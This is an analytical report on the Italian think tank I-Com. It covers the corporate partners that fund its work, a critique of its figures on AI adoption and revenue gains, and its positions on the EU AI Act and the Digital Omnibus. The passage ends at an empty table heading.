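# Istituto per la Competitività (I-Com) and its work on artificial intelligence and the EU AI Act

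## What is I-Com, and who pays for its work on AI?

The Istituto per la Competitività (Institute for Competitiveness, or I-Com) is an Italian think tank with offices in Rome and Brussels. A group of scholars, professionals and managers founded it in 2005 as a non-profit association. It studies what helps or holds back the Italian and European economies, and its *About us* page lists five fields of work: digitalisation, energy, innovation, health and institutions. The page doesn't list artificial intelligence separately, but AI now takes up much of the digital work and some of the energy work. I-Com publishes reports and policy briefs, holds conferences and "policy breakfasts", and comments on draft laws in Rome and Brussels. Companies with a stake in those laws support a good part of this activity.

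### People and networks

Stefano da Empoli, I-Com's founder and president, is involved in most of its work on AI. He is an economist who teaches political economy and economic policy at Roma Tre University in Rome. Silvia Compagnucci, a vice president, is a lawyer who trained in antitrust and market regulation. She worked in the legal service of Italy's communications regulator and then in regulatory affairs at the energy company E.ON. An older, undated I-Com brochure lists her as director of the digital area. The other vice president, Franco D'Amore, is a physicist with a background in energy who also helped to set up the institute.

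I-Com belongs to two networks relevant to its AI work. One is PromethEUs, made up of I-Com and three other southern European think tanks: the Elcano Royal Institute in Spain, IOBE in Greece and the Institute of Public Policy in Portugal. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the network as independent, and the four members publish joint studies on EU economic and digital policy. A PromethEUs programme for an event on the AI Act lists da Empoli on a panel with speakers from the other three members.

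The second network is larger and takes a firmer policy position. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, launched the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance (GTIPA) with ten founding members in July 2016 (ITIF, 2016). Its aims were to promote freer trade and curb "innovation mercantilism", ITIF's term for governments that favour their own technology industries at other countries' expense. I-Com joined on 18 July 2017. I-Com (2017) counted 19 members then and placed the alliance between an extreme liberalism that leaves governments nothing to do and an anti-globalist populism. According to ITIF's *Coalitions and Working Groups* page, ITIF still leads the alliance, which now has more than 50 think tanks in 40 countries. Members must endorse its founding principles, so I-Com has committed itself to a position on trade and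 innovation. I-Com (2025) reported that da Empoli and the Italian think tank Competere wrote a chapter on Italy in September 2025 for a GTIPA report on the benefits of deregulation.

### From energy and telecoms to AI

For roughly its first decade, I-Com worked mainly on energy, telecoms and health. Its entry in the directory of the Anna Lindh Foundation, which connects civil-society groups around the Mediterranean, dates from 2017 or later and does not mention AI. The projects it lists cover solar power, energy efficiency in manufacturing, Balkan electricity regulators and energy subsidies in Tunisia.

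The earliest AI work that can be dated is from 2019, though I-Com's archive may hold something older. From January to May 2019, da Empoli sat on a group of 30 experts picked by Italy's economic development ministry (MISE) to draft proposals for a national AI strategy. MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l’intelligenza artificiale* (2019) lists him among the members. In October 2019, Bocconi University's publishing house published his book on AI and Italian industry. In an interview that December for Adecco Group's *The industrial challenge to artificial intelligence*, he compared AI to electricity and said that Italy's main weakness was skills, above all in small firms. By July 2020, the institute was producing its own AI figures. In testimony transcribed in Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2020), da Empoli showed senators an I-Com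 estimate of Italy's AI ecosystem and an I-Com index of how ready each EU country was to adopt AI.

I-Com later worked on regulation, publishing a policy brief called *Fine-Tuning the AI Act* on 24 February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. In October 2023 its annual report on digital networks included a count of online searches about AI, made with the marketing-data firm ByTek. I-Com (2023) collected the newspaper coverage, which focused on the boom in searches after the launch of ChatGPT. By 2025 most of I-Com's large projects included AI, and one, on data centres and electricity, had AI in its name.

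### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, but requires checks, documentation and human oversight. For systems like chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses carry few or no new obligations. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, regardless of how the models are used. Developers of the most powerful models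 have further duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk duties.

The EU AI Act imposes different obligations and costs on a company that trains large models, a software house that builds AI into payroll programs and a bank that uses AI to score loans. Each would ask lawmakers for different changes, so it helps to know which kinds of company fund an institute that writes about the Act.

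### Where the money comes from

The fullest public description of I-Com's finances is in the same Mediterranean directory. The Anna Lindh Foundation's *Istituto per la Competitività* entry lists a yearly budget of €1.4 million, funded by private memberships, sponsorships and consultancies. The entry appears to be based on I-Com's own description of itself, and the budget figure, the only one found for this report, could be most of a decade old.

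According to the entry, every supporting member sits alongside the founders in an Assembly of Members, which approves the annual budget and the plan of activities. The board, made up of the president and the area directors, drafts both documents, and an external auditor checks the finances. On this description, supporting members have a formal say over the programme of work. This does not amount to a say over a study's conclusions, but it is more than a donor to a university department would normally get.

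On its *Mission* page, I-Com says it may act "on its own initiative or upon request from partners", and lists activities including conferences, position papers and proposals for bills. Nothing public shows that a partner has ever requested a bill. I-Com's one clear statement about its independence is on the same page, where it promises to combine analytical rigour with "absolute independence from political parties" but makes no similar promise about companies.

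### The partners of 2025

The record is better for individual studies, because I-Com names the project partners, the companies and public bodies that support a particular study or event. For two of the four projects below, the partner lists come from I-Com's own press releases on the networks report (I-Com, 2025) and the data centres report (I-Com, 2025). The list for the study of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) comes from an article in the newspaper La Stampa, reproduced in an I-Com press review (I-Com, 2025). The list for Futur#Lab, a telecoms project that I-Com runs with the consultancy Join Group Business Advisory, comes from a trade-press article that one of the partners posted on its website for investors (Unidata, 2025).

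| Project | Output in 2025 | Partners named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observatory on next-generation networks, 17th edition | Annual report, 30 October | Amazon, Energee3, Eolo, Google, Inwit, Open Fiber, Qualcomm, Wind Tre |
| Energ-IA | Report on data centres and AI, 13 November | AWS, Edison, GSE, ING, Terna |
| Study of AI in SMEs | Research covered on 17 June | TeamSystem |
| Futur#Lab | Paper on telecoms and energy, July | Ericsson, Inwit, Open Fiber, Unidata, WindTre |

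AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing arm, so the table holds fifteen separate backers, and telecoms firms are the largest group. Open Fiber builds fibre lines and rents them to other operators, Inwit owns mobile masts, Ericsson makes network equipment, and Wind Tre, Eolo and Unidata sell connections to households and businesses. The Futur#Lab paper, for which I-Com and Join Group surveyed firms in the sector, makes it fairly clear what such companies want from policy. Sixty per cent complained of too few incentives for infrastructure that joins telecoms and energy, half of high energy costs, and 40% of regulation and bureaucracy. Most of the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit a sample of about ten firms, but it is unclear from the article whether the five partners were among them. The paper recommended that the communications and energy regulators set up joint working groups. A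 further Futur#Lab report followed in January 2026, and the coverage that Unidata (2026) circulated focuses on the simpler rules that the EU's planned Digital Networks Act promises operators.

The telecoms industry has commented on AI law through its trade bodies. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, joined Connect Europe in welcoming parts of the Digital Omnibus on AI while it was still a proposal. They asked for quick adoption and simpler deadlines for the high-risk duties.

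Amazon and Google have a more direct stake. Both sell cloud computing and AI services and build the data centres that run them. Both also develop general-purpose models, so the AI Act's rules for developers of those models apply to them. Google has published an agenda for AI in Italy, with suggestions to Italian and EU institutions for the political cycle that began with the 2024 European elections. Qualcomm designs chips for phones and other connected devices, and benefits when AI runs on them. The release names Energee3 but doesn't describe it.

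The Energ-IA partners all have a stake in a single bottleneck, electricity for data centres. AWS needs power and grid connections. Edison sells electricity and gas, Terna runs the national high-voltage grid, and ING is a bank with an interest in financing large projects. Not every partner is a private firm with something to sell, since GSE is a state-owned company that administers Italy's incentives for renewable energy.

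TeamSystem sells accounting and management software to small businesses and professionals. I-Com's study with the company found that small businesses would gain from adopting AI but need skills and incentives to do so. Public incentives for AI adoption would partly pay for products like TeamSystem's.

### What is disclosed and what is missing

I-Com deserves some credit for naming partners in its press releases, since a reader of the networks report can quickly learn that Google and Amazon backed it. But the releases omit the sums, and their wording is vague. I-Com "promoted" the observatory "in collaboration with" its eight partners, carried out Energ-IA "with the partnership of" five, and did the SME research "with" TeamSystem. A reader can't tell from these phrases who paid what, or even whether money changed hands, although the funding sources in the foundation's directory make it likely.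 The releases also omit who chose the research questions, whether partners saw drafts, and whether they could have stopped publication.

The obvious place to look for more is the EU Transparency Register. Its *Guidelines* define it as a public database of those who try to influence EU policy, law or decision-making, under rules in force since July 2021. The European Commission's *Transparency register* page says that it shows which interests are being pursued, by whom and with what budgets, and that commissioners, their cabinets and Commission managers publish their meetings with lobbyists. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted over 17,000 registered organisations. LobbyFacts, a project of the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, keeps copies of the entries going back to 2012.

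Much of I-Com's Brussels programme seems to be the kind of activity the register is meant to cover. The events on I-Com's *Bruxelles* page include a policy breakfast on the Digital Omnibus on 4 February 2026 and a discussion of the Digital Networks Act two weeks later. Web searches turned up no I-Com entry in the register, and so no declared staff, contributors or Commission meetings. This is only weak evidence that I-Com is unregistered, because confirming it would require a search of the register's own database. Even if I-Com has an entry, it might not include a lobbying budget. Organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to state one since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' page on another research body, *International Tax and Investment Center (ITIC)*.

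I-Com also lists partners on its website. Tobacco Tactics, a site that tracks the tobacco industry's allies, recorded some of them in its profile *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)*. On 14 October 2020 they included Amazon, Enel, Google, Huawei, Johnson & Johnson, MSD, Qualcomm and the EU office of British American Tobacco (BAT). Amazon, Google and Qualcomm were therefore backing I-Com five years before the 2025 networks report.

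### What a list of sponsors can show

The BAT episode is the closest the record comes to a test of whether partners affect what I-Com writes. In May 2020 I-Com told a Commission consultation on cancer that a strategy for smokers should include e-cigarettes. In a July factsheet it urged authorities to encourage "harm reduction", and in September, after a round table with members of the European Parliament, it recommended making smokeless tobacco products, which BAT sells, more available. By 3 November BAT's name was no longer on the partners page.

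Tobacco Tactics has no contract, payment or email linking BAT to I-Com's work on smokeless tobacco, although the timing makes it reasonable to ask whether I-Com would have taken up the subject without BAT. Health was already one of I-Com's fields, the Commission had opened the consultation to everyone, and by I-Com's own count nearly a fifth of the submissions supported harm-reduction plans for alcohol and tobacco.

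Sponsorship is most likely to affect I-Com's AI studies in the choice of subject. A company that can help decide which figures I-Com collects does not need to change any of them. In 2025, for instance, when Amazon and Google were among the partners, the networks observatory widened its usual survey on the demand for connectivity to ask Italians about data centres. The opening summary of the release calls opinion favourable and says that 51.8% stress the economic benefits. Further down, the release reports that nearly half the respondents had not heard of any data centre in their area, over a fifth were not interested, and 25.9% took a positive view against 5.7% who took a negative one. In the same release, da Empoli urges local authorities to resist "minority but often vocal" opposition to 5G masts, broadband and data centres. Nearly every partner would welcome this message, though it may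 also be exactly what he thinks.

Sponsors also choose, and they will tend to fund an institute that already agrees with them. I-Com has sided with companies that appear on none of the four lists. In September 2024 it announced that it had signed an open letter on AI rules alongside Meta, which had coordinated the letter, according to MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation*. Fortune (2024) reported that the letter called for quick and consistent decisions from privacy regulators so that companies could train AI on European data. Ericsson, which also signed, is a Futur#Lab partner, but Meta is not listed in any of the 2025 projects.

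Da Empoli's main argument is also older than the 2025 sponsorships. He told the Senate in July 2020 that Italy was mostly a user of AI, so policy should help even the smallest firms adopt it. He said his October 2019 book rested on the same distinction between developing AI and adopting it. TeamSystem could therefore have chosen I-Com as a research partner because of views he already held. But this does little to show that I-Com was independent, because Amazon, Google and Qualcomm were on its partners page less than three months after the hearing, and no public record shows when they became partners.

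## What does I-Com's research say about AI in the economy, and how sound are its figures?

I-Com's main study of AI in Italian business is *L'impresa dell'IA*, which the institute wrote with TeamSystem and presented in Rome on 17 June 2025. The study reports that firms that used AI in 2024 had 12% more revenue than similar firms that did not, but AI may or may not have caused the difference. It also estimates that Italian business would earn about €1,300 billion more if 60% of firms used AI by 2030. That estimate is almost certainly wrong by a wide margin.

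### The 12% gap

Istat, Italy's national statistics agency, surveys firms about their use of digital technology. I-Com took the individual answers of about 18,000 firms with at least ten employees and compared the revenue of those using at least one AI technology with that of other firms in the same sector, size group and area. It also controlled for the use of other digital technologies, so the 12% is meant to exclude any gains from those.

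These controls matter because 6.9% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI in 2024, against 32.5% of those with 250 or more, so a raw comparison would mostly have measured size. But the data cover a single survey round, so they can't show whether the AI use or the higher revenue came first. A firm with good managers, growing sales and spare money is more likely to try AI, and it would probably have earned more than its rivals anyway.

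A better test follows the same firms over time. Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026) did this in *L’adozione dell’intelligenza artificiale*, a Bank of Italy paper, with about 900 firms that answered the Bank's survey throughout 2022–26. Some started using AI in 2024, others in 2025 or 2026. The economists compared the change in each group's results with the change among firms that had not yet started, matching them by sector, size, area and willingness in 2022 to invest in advanced technology. This comparison removes any fixed advantage the adopters already had.

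The economists found no systematic effect on turnover per worker, employment or investment. If AI had quickly raised revenue by 12%, some of the rise should have appeared in turnover per worker or in the number of workers. They warn that the period is short and that the costs of reorganising a firm can come before the benefits. They also can't rule out that faster-growing firms adopt AI first, though this would normally make AI look better than it is. In the Bank's survey, 70% of AI users said that it had not yet affected labour productivity, while half expected a gain within three years.

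AI may still be useful to firms. Bellomarini and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by about 40%, and two studies from 2026 that find positive effects on whole firms. For now, though, I-Com's 12% figure is better evidence of which firms use AI than of how AI affects them.

### The €1,300 billion

I-Com's exact figure is €1,299 billion. To go from 8.2% of firms to 60%, another 51.8% of firms would have to adopt AI. If they were of average size and each gained 12% in revenue, total revenue would rise by about 6.2% (0.518 × 0.12). For that rise to equal €1,299 billion, the combined revenue of all firms would have to start at about €21,000 billion, roughly ten times Italy's GDP of a little over €2,000 billion. Revenue is larger than GDP because it counts the same materials each time one firm sells them to another, but it isn't ten times larger.

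I-Com appears to have calculated the €1,299 billion by multiplying the number of new adopters by an average gain of €10.2 million. The study counts just over 246,000 firms with more than ten staff. Of these, 51.8% is about 127,400 firms, and dividing €1,299 billion among them gives €10.2 million each. This is consistent with a news agency report, reproduced by I-Com, that a politician at the launch said adopters had on average over €10 million more revenue than non-adopters.

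If €10.2 million is 12% of a firm's revenue, its revenue is €85 million. Few Italian firms are close to that size. Da Empoli himself said that over 90% of Italian businesses have fewer than 50 staff. The EU's ceiling for a small firm is €10 million in revenue or total assets, so the average new adopter would have to gain more than the entire revenue of many small firms.

The discrepancy probably comes from the sample. Surveys like Istat's usually cover most large firms but only a fraction of small ones. Unless I-Com weighted the answers to correct for this, the average across its 18,000 firms would be far higher than the average across all 246,000.

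The headline figure would be implausible even as a total over several years, and none of the press accounts describes it as one. If adoption rose evenly to 60% over five years, the total gains would be only three times the final year's, and the firms would still need revenue of about €7,000 billion to reach the figure. Applying the study's own 12% to a more believable €4,000 billion gives roughly €250 billion a year, a fifth of the headline figure. The La Stampa article in the press review also credited the whole sum to SMEs, although the 246,000 firms include large ones.

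Even the smaller figure is optimistic. A rise of 6.2% over five years is about 1.2% a year, while Bellomarini and colleagues report simulations in which AI adds between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points a year to Italian productivity over a decade. Productivity and revenue are different measures, but I-Com's scenario would still be at or above the top of that range.

The range is wide because such forecasts multiply several uncertain numbers. These are usually the share of tasks AI could affect, the share of those where using it is profitable, the saving on each task and the weight of labour in the affected work. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses 0.199, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.57, which give about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the first three and get 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much.

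I-Com's scenario changes only the share of firms with at least one AI technology. That share is a poor measure of any of these, because a firm that pays for one chatbot counts as an adopter. In the Bank of Italy's survey, 32% of firms with at least 20 staff used AI in early 2026, but only 5% used it intensively.

The EU's Digital Decade, its programme of digital goals for 2030, aims for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI. The 60% that the press coverage presents as the EU target appears to be the figure Italy set for itself under the same programme. A Milano Finanza article in I-Com's press review seems to mix the two. It puts Italy, at 8.2%, about 11% of the way to the 60% target, but 8.2 is nearly 14% of 60 and about 11% of 75.

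### Skills and subsidies

The study also included a survey of SMEs, which I-Com ran with the small-business arm of Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation. Of the firms already using AI, 67.4% named lack of skills as the main obstacle, and 34.8% named resistance to change. More than half of all respondents rated their skills as poor, a further 7.4% rated them as very poor or non-existent, and 2.2% rated them as very good. Only 12.4% had already organised training.

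These percentages are based on few firms. The survey had 156 participants, about a third of whom used AI. The users' answers are consistent with a group of 46, so 67.4% would be 31 firms. The skills ratings are consistent with 135 respondents, so probably only three firms chose "very good". The participants also used AI at about four times the national rate for 2024. Among the users, 86.9% called its effect positive or very positive, while a larger Bank of Italy survey that asked a narrower question found much less positive results.

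Still, the finding on skills is probably right, because other surveys had similar results. Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2023) reports that lack of skills was an obstacle for 55.1% of firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Digitale*, a news agency report of 24 November 2026, covers a survey by the trade association Assintel in which nearly half of firms named skills as the main obstacle to going digital. The seven AI suppliers that I-Com interviewed also mentioned skills, as well as managers' limited knowledge of the tools.

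Partly for this reason, I-Com asked for training for company decision-makers and more support from advice centres called Digital Innovation Hubs. It also wanted simpler access to Transizione 5.0, the government's tax-credit scheme for digital and energy-saving investment, and incentives that cover software rented by subscription ("software as a service"), which TeamSystem sells. There is a fair case for covering subscriptions, since a scheme built around buying equipment fits badly with monthly fees, and small firms often find renting easier.

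The Bank of Italy economists agree that the state has a role, because small firms struggle to judge what AI could do for them and some of the benefits go to others. But they want less reliance on loosely targeted subsidies and more specialised suppliers, shared data, legal certainty and hands-on help for firms. They also cite a model of the earlier wave of computing in southern Europe, in which only better management, not subsidies for technology or education, closed the productivity gap with Germany. This evidence fits I-Com's case for training managers better than its case for tax breaks.

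### Adoption and the year 2152

In its October 2025 report on digital networks, I-Com put Italian AI adoption at 8.2% in 2024, against 13.5% in the EU and 19.7% in Germany. The Italian and EU figures match the January 2025 edition of Istat's *Imprese e ICT*, but they were out of date within weeks of the report. In the December 2025 edition, the Italian share had doubled to 16.4%. The EU average for 2025 was 20.0%, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, so Italy's gap with the EU had narrowed from 5.3 percentage points to 3.6.

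Newer surveys give higher figures, partly because they cover different firms. On 29 October 2026 Istat published the first results of its business census, *Censimento permanente delle imprese 2025* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ai* quotes Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, as saying the census found that 23.2% of firms with at least ten staff used AI, and 16.5% of those with at least three.

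| Survey | Firms covered | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Istat, digital technology survey, 2024 | 10 or more staff | 8.2% |
| Istat, digital technology survey, 2025 | 10 or more staff | 16.4% |
| Istat, business census, published October 2026 | 10 or more staff | 23.2% |
| Bank of Italy, early 2026 | 20 or more staff | 32% |
| I-Com and Confindustria, 2025 | 156 SMEs | About a third |

The October report claimed that Italian SMEs would not reach the EU's digitalisation target until 2152. The target is for 90% of them to have at least a basic level of digital technology, and 70.2% had reached that level. Closing a gap of 19.8 points in about 127 years means gaining 0.16 points a year, so I-Com evidently extended the latest rate of growth in a straight line. The date depends heavily on that rate, falling in the 2120s at 0.2 points a year and in the 2220s at 0.1. It is therefore useful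 mainly as a sign that progress had almost stopped, which I-Com also says. The forecast that Italians will reach the target for digital skills in 2481 should be read the same way.

Straight-line projection can fail badly for AI adoption. According to Istat, the share of Italian firms using AI fell from 6.2% in 2021 to 5.0% in 2023, and a line through those two points never reaches 60%. Extending the rise to 8.2% in 2024 puts adoption at 60% in about 2040, while extending the rise to 16.4% in 2025 puts it there in 2030 or 2031. Da Empoli warned in June 2025 that Italy would miss its 2030 targets at the current pace. He may still be right, but the 2025 figure removed much of the support for his warning as it applies to AI.

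Other figures in the October release also need care. It states that 8.2% of firms use AI, then that 20% of companies use generative AI, 43% are experimenting with it and 28% are considering it. These figures must come from different groups of firms, but the release doesn't identify them. It also puts the share of Italian adults using AI tools at 25.8%. Reuters' *Italy is euro zone laggard on AI usage, official data shows* (2026) reports a lower official figure for 2025, 19.9% of people aged 16 to 74, compared with 32.7% across the EU, and only Romania scored lower. Either figure supports I-Com's broad message that Italy lags.

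The release's opening summary is more positive about online searches, ranking Italy first in Europe for interest in the benefits and risks of AI, based on about 50 searches per 100,000 people for benefits and 20 for risks. But Italy came last of the five countries studied for searches about AI in general, with just over 160,000 per 100,000 people, compared with more than 800,000 in Germany.

I-Com's count of university courses is more useful because it collected new data. For 2025/26 the institute found 1,143 courses, degrees and doctoral projects on AI, although the categories in its release add up to 1,126, leaving 17 unaccounted for. Of the total, 786 are single modules within broader degrees, and only 57 are full bachelor's or master's degrees in AI. Lazio, the region around Rome, had the most specialised courses, with 85, while Molise, Basilicata and Valle d'Aosta had none. The count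 can show where a student would struggle to find a course, but not how many people are learning about AI or how well.

### Data centres and electricity

Energ-IA, I-Com's project on AI and electricity, relies mostly on figures from other sources, so its report is best used as a digest. At the launch, I-Com (2025) described the method as a review of the literature and public sources, plus three closed round tables with companies, ministries, regulators and members of parliament.

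The report's central forecast comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which says that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that their consumption could rise from 416 terawatt-hours to 946 by 2030, an increase of 127%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. For AI alone, the report cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, that everyday use of models takes 60% of the energy, training 30% and development 10%.

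I-Com counted 209 active data centres in Italy in October 2025, 73 of them in the province of Milan. Its May figure was about 170. It seems unlikely that about 40 opened in five months, so the two counts probably used different sources or definitions.

Developers had also asked Terna, the grid operator, for 44 gigawatts of connections, 60% of it in Lombardy. That is equal to 45% of the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2024, which the report puts at 97 gigawatts. Most of the requested capacity will surely never be built, but the requests show where the pressure on the grid is, and I-Com is right to flag the concentration around Milan.

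The claims about benefits are less well supported. The report cites an IEA estimate that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes by 2035. That cut depends on adoption in industry, transport and buildings, whereas the new data centres will use power whatever they are used for.

I-Com also expects Italy's AI market to reach €28 billion by 2030. Assintel puts it at just over €2 billion in 2026, growing by 40% a year, which would make it about €8 billion in 2030. To reach €28 billion from Assintel's 2026 figure, the market would have to nearly double every year. Definitions of "the AI market" vary a lot, and a broad enough one might explain the difference.

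### Da Empoli's books and articles

Da Empoli's own writing has shifted from what AI might do for the economy to how firms should use it. In 2023 he published *L'economia di ChatGPT. Tra false paure e veri rischi* ("The economics of ChatGPT: between false fears and real risks"). That November, he and Maria Rosaria Della Porta contributed a chapter to a PromethEUs paper, relying on Goldman Sachs and McKinsey forecasts of large economic gains from generative AI.

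Those forecasts date from ChatGPT's first year, and it's too early to judge whether they were right. Adoption has grown as the optimists expected, more than tripling in Italy between 2023 and 2025, but productivity gains have yet to show up clearly in Italian firms' results.

His latest book, *Intelligenza artificiale e competitività* (2025), is more practical. Written with Luca Gatto, a manager at the export credit company Sace, it guides managers through introducing AI in eight steps. In an interview with Rusconi, in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance*, the two said that the most common mistake is thinking that technology is the crucial issue, when organisation and training matter much more. They advised firms to start from a real business need, run a few small projects, measure the results and expand only what works.

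This advice is sensible and fits what the Bank of Italy economists found, but it fits less well with I-Com's own headline. Rusconi described the 12% to the authors as the average increase in revenue for companies that adopt AI. In their published answer, they discussed where the gain is easiest to measure but did not question whether AI had caused it. If organisation and training matter most, a firm that merely buys its first AI tool should not expect 12% more revenue, yet the €1,300 billion scenario assumes that some 127,000 firms would get that increase.

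## What has I-Com argued about the EU AI Act?

I-Com has mostly argued that the EU should make the AI Act clearer and easier to apply, a milder position than some business groups have taken. Its most detailed criticisms, from 2023 and 2026, concern vague rules more than strict ones. Between those years, its president signed a letter organised by Meta that went further.

### The 2023 policy brief

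I-Com wrote its brief on the draft law for an event on 8 February 2023. The published summary of I-Com's *Fine-Tuning the AI Act* starts with definitions. I-Com worried that member states would interpret terms such as "subliminal technique" differently. An EU regulation is meant to give every member state the same rules, so a company facing 27 interpretations of one term would lose much of that benefit.

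I-Com was right about the term "subliminal techniques". Article 5 of the final Act bans AI that uses them to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but the Act doesn't define them. The Commission tried to fill the gap with non-binding guidelines in February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. I-Com also singled out the phrase "in a view to", which seems to refer to the draft definition of a provider. That definition covered anyone who developed a system "with a view to" putting it on the market. Lawmakers dropped those words, and the final definition covers whoever actually puts the system on the market.

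I-Com also doubted that the draft put every activity in the right risk class, especially biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. It is unclear from the summary whether I-Com wanted stricter or looser rules. The final Act splits the technology across several classes. It bans police from using live identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Other remote identification is high-risk, while simple verification, such as unlocking a phone with one's face, is not. The categories are clearer than in the draft, but a company selling face recognition still has to check its product against several of them.

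The brief raised three more topics, and all of them got more space in the final law:

- **General-purpose AI.** The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for it, and the final Act has a whole chapter. I-Com was hardly alone in raising the subject. ChatGPT had come out ten weeks before the event, and the member states had already agreed on a position that covered such systems.
- **Sandboxes.** These are schemes in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The draft made them optional. The final Act requires every country to have at least one, and lets countries share them, which answers I-Com's question about cross-border schemes.
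- **Training.** I-Com wanted both regulators and companies to improve their skills. The Act requires national authorities to employ people who understand AI, and it originally required companies to ensure that their staff did too.

### PromethEUs and biometrics in late 2023

The four PromethEUs think tanks discussed the Act in Lisbon on 2 October 2023. The programme for the conference, PromethEUs' *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the Portuguese Institute of Public Policy on regulation, Elcano on geopolitics, IOBE on readiness for AI and I-Com on the impact of generative AI. The joint paper that followed in November, PromethEUs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), divides the topics in the same way.

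The network presented the whole paper as its contribution to the debate on the Act, but Steffen Hoernig and André Ilharco of the Portuguese institute wrote the chapter on the law. They discussed the questions that negotiators still had to settle, including how to define AI, when to allow live biometric surveillance and whether a board or an executive office should oversee enforcement. They also asked whether annexes that the EU can amend would keep the law up to date with a fast-moving technology. In I-Com's chapter on generative AI, da Empoli and Della Porta argued that the EU could manage the risks by adapting its existing rules.

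I-Com returned to biometrics on 4 December 2023, days before negotiators reached a deal, with an article by Valentina Mauro called "AI Act: Limiting the use of Remote Biometric Identification", which is listed on its *Publications* page. The title suggests sympathy for limits, but it would fit a neutral account of the negotiations equally well.

### The letter that Meta organised

The open letter that I-Com signed alongside Meta, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, was published on 19 September 2024, about seven weeks after the Act entered into force. According to PYMNTS's *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024), it ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times. About fifty people signed, including Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta and the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Spotify and Klarna. ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy*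 (2024) highlighted the Italian names, including Prada, Pirelli, EssilorLuxottica and the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi. Da Empoli signed as president of I-Com, and people from other policy institutes, such as the Tony Blair Institute, also signed.

The signatories criticized how national data protection authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The letter doesn't mention the AI Act. The signatories argued that Europe would miss out on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and multimodal models, which handle text, images and speech together. They wrote that companies would not spend billions on AI for Europeans without knowing which European data they could use for training.

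Meta had an immediate interest in the answer. It had been training its models on users' public posts, and paused this in the EU in June 2024 after privacy activists complained to the authorities. Meyer (2024) explained in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* that the activists argued Meta had no secure legal basis for the training. They also cited the GDPR's rule on "purpose limitation", since people who joined Facebook years ago had not signed up to train an AI.

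The lawyer Max Schrems, whose organisation had filed the complaints, partly agreed with the letter. He told Meyer that the authorities held conflicting views and that some of their guidance showed a poor understanding of how language models work. The European Commission replied that it was increasing its support for AI innovation. According to OODAloop, it added that the next justice commissioner would have to make sure data protection law met both commercial and law enforcement needs.

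Schrems's reply helps to separate two requests that the letter combines. The first is for consistent and quick decisions, which almost everyone wants, and the second is for decisions that "enable European data to be used in AI training". If all the national authorities had quickly agreed that Meta needed each user's consent, they would have met the first request and refused the second. I-Com had also asked for consistency in 2023, but by signing the letter, da Empoli backed a particular outcome in a dispute Meta was then fighting.

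I-Com's announcement described the letter as a call for a comprehensive AI strategy that balances technological progress with ethical considerations. The letter is much narrower than that, although it does promise to respect the GDPR's underlying values and praises "responsibly built" AI. The announcement doesn't mention training data.

### Towards simplification

Over the next year, I-Com's work on AI rules became part of a wider campaign about European competitiveness. I-Com's *Events Brussels* page lists a talk on the AI Act on 20 September 2024, the day after the letter appeared, and a discussion in November on AI and the single market. In May 2025 the institute presented the final report of Cantiere Europa ("Building Site Europe"), a series of policy events, at the European Parliament. In its summary, I-Com's *A Roadmap for Europe's Competitiveness and Innovation* describes the EU as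 behind on AI, cloud computing and 5G coverage. It builds on Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report, in which he argued that limits on storing and processing data were holding back European AI.

PromethEUs took up the same theme on 2 July 2025, again at the Parliament. I-Com's *Simplify to Compete* (2025) announced a first chapter evaluating EU efforts to streamline digital rules and a second on Simplex, Portugal's programme for cutting paperwork. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the study also looked at the planned "28th regime", a single set of company rules that firms could choose in place of national ones. The announcement gives no authors for the chapters, so the position is the network's and not necessarily I-Com's.

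### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI together with a general Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity. Lawmakers dealt with the AI part faster. *The Digital Omnibus*, an I-Com background paper (Caramitti and da Empoli, 2026), describes the proposals. *From Dialogue to Delivery*, a longer I-Com report (Ala, Caramitti and colleagues, 2026), describes the compromise between Parliament and member states. Comparing the two papers with the final law shows how much the text changed.

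| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
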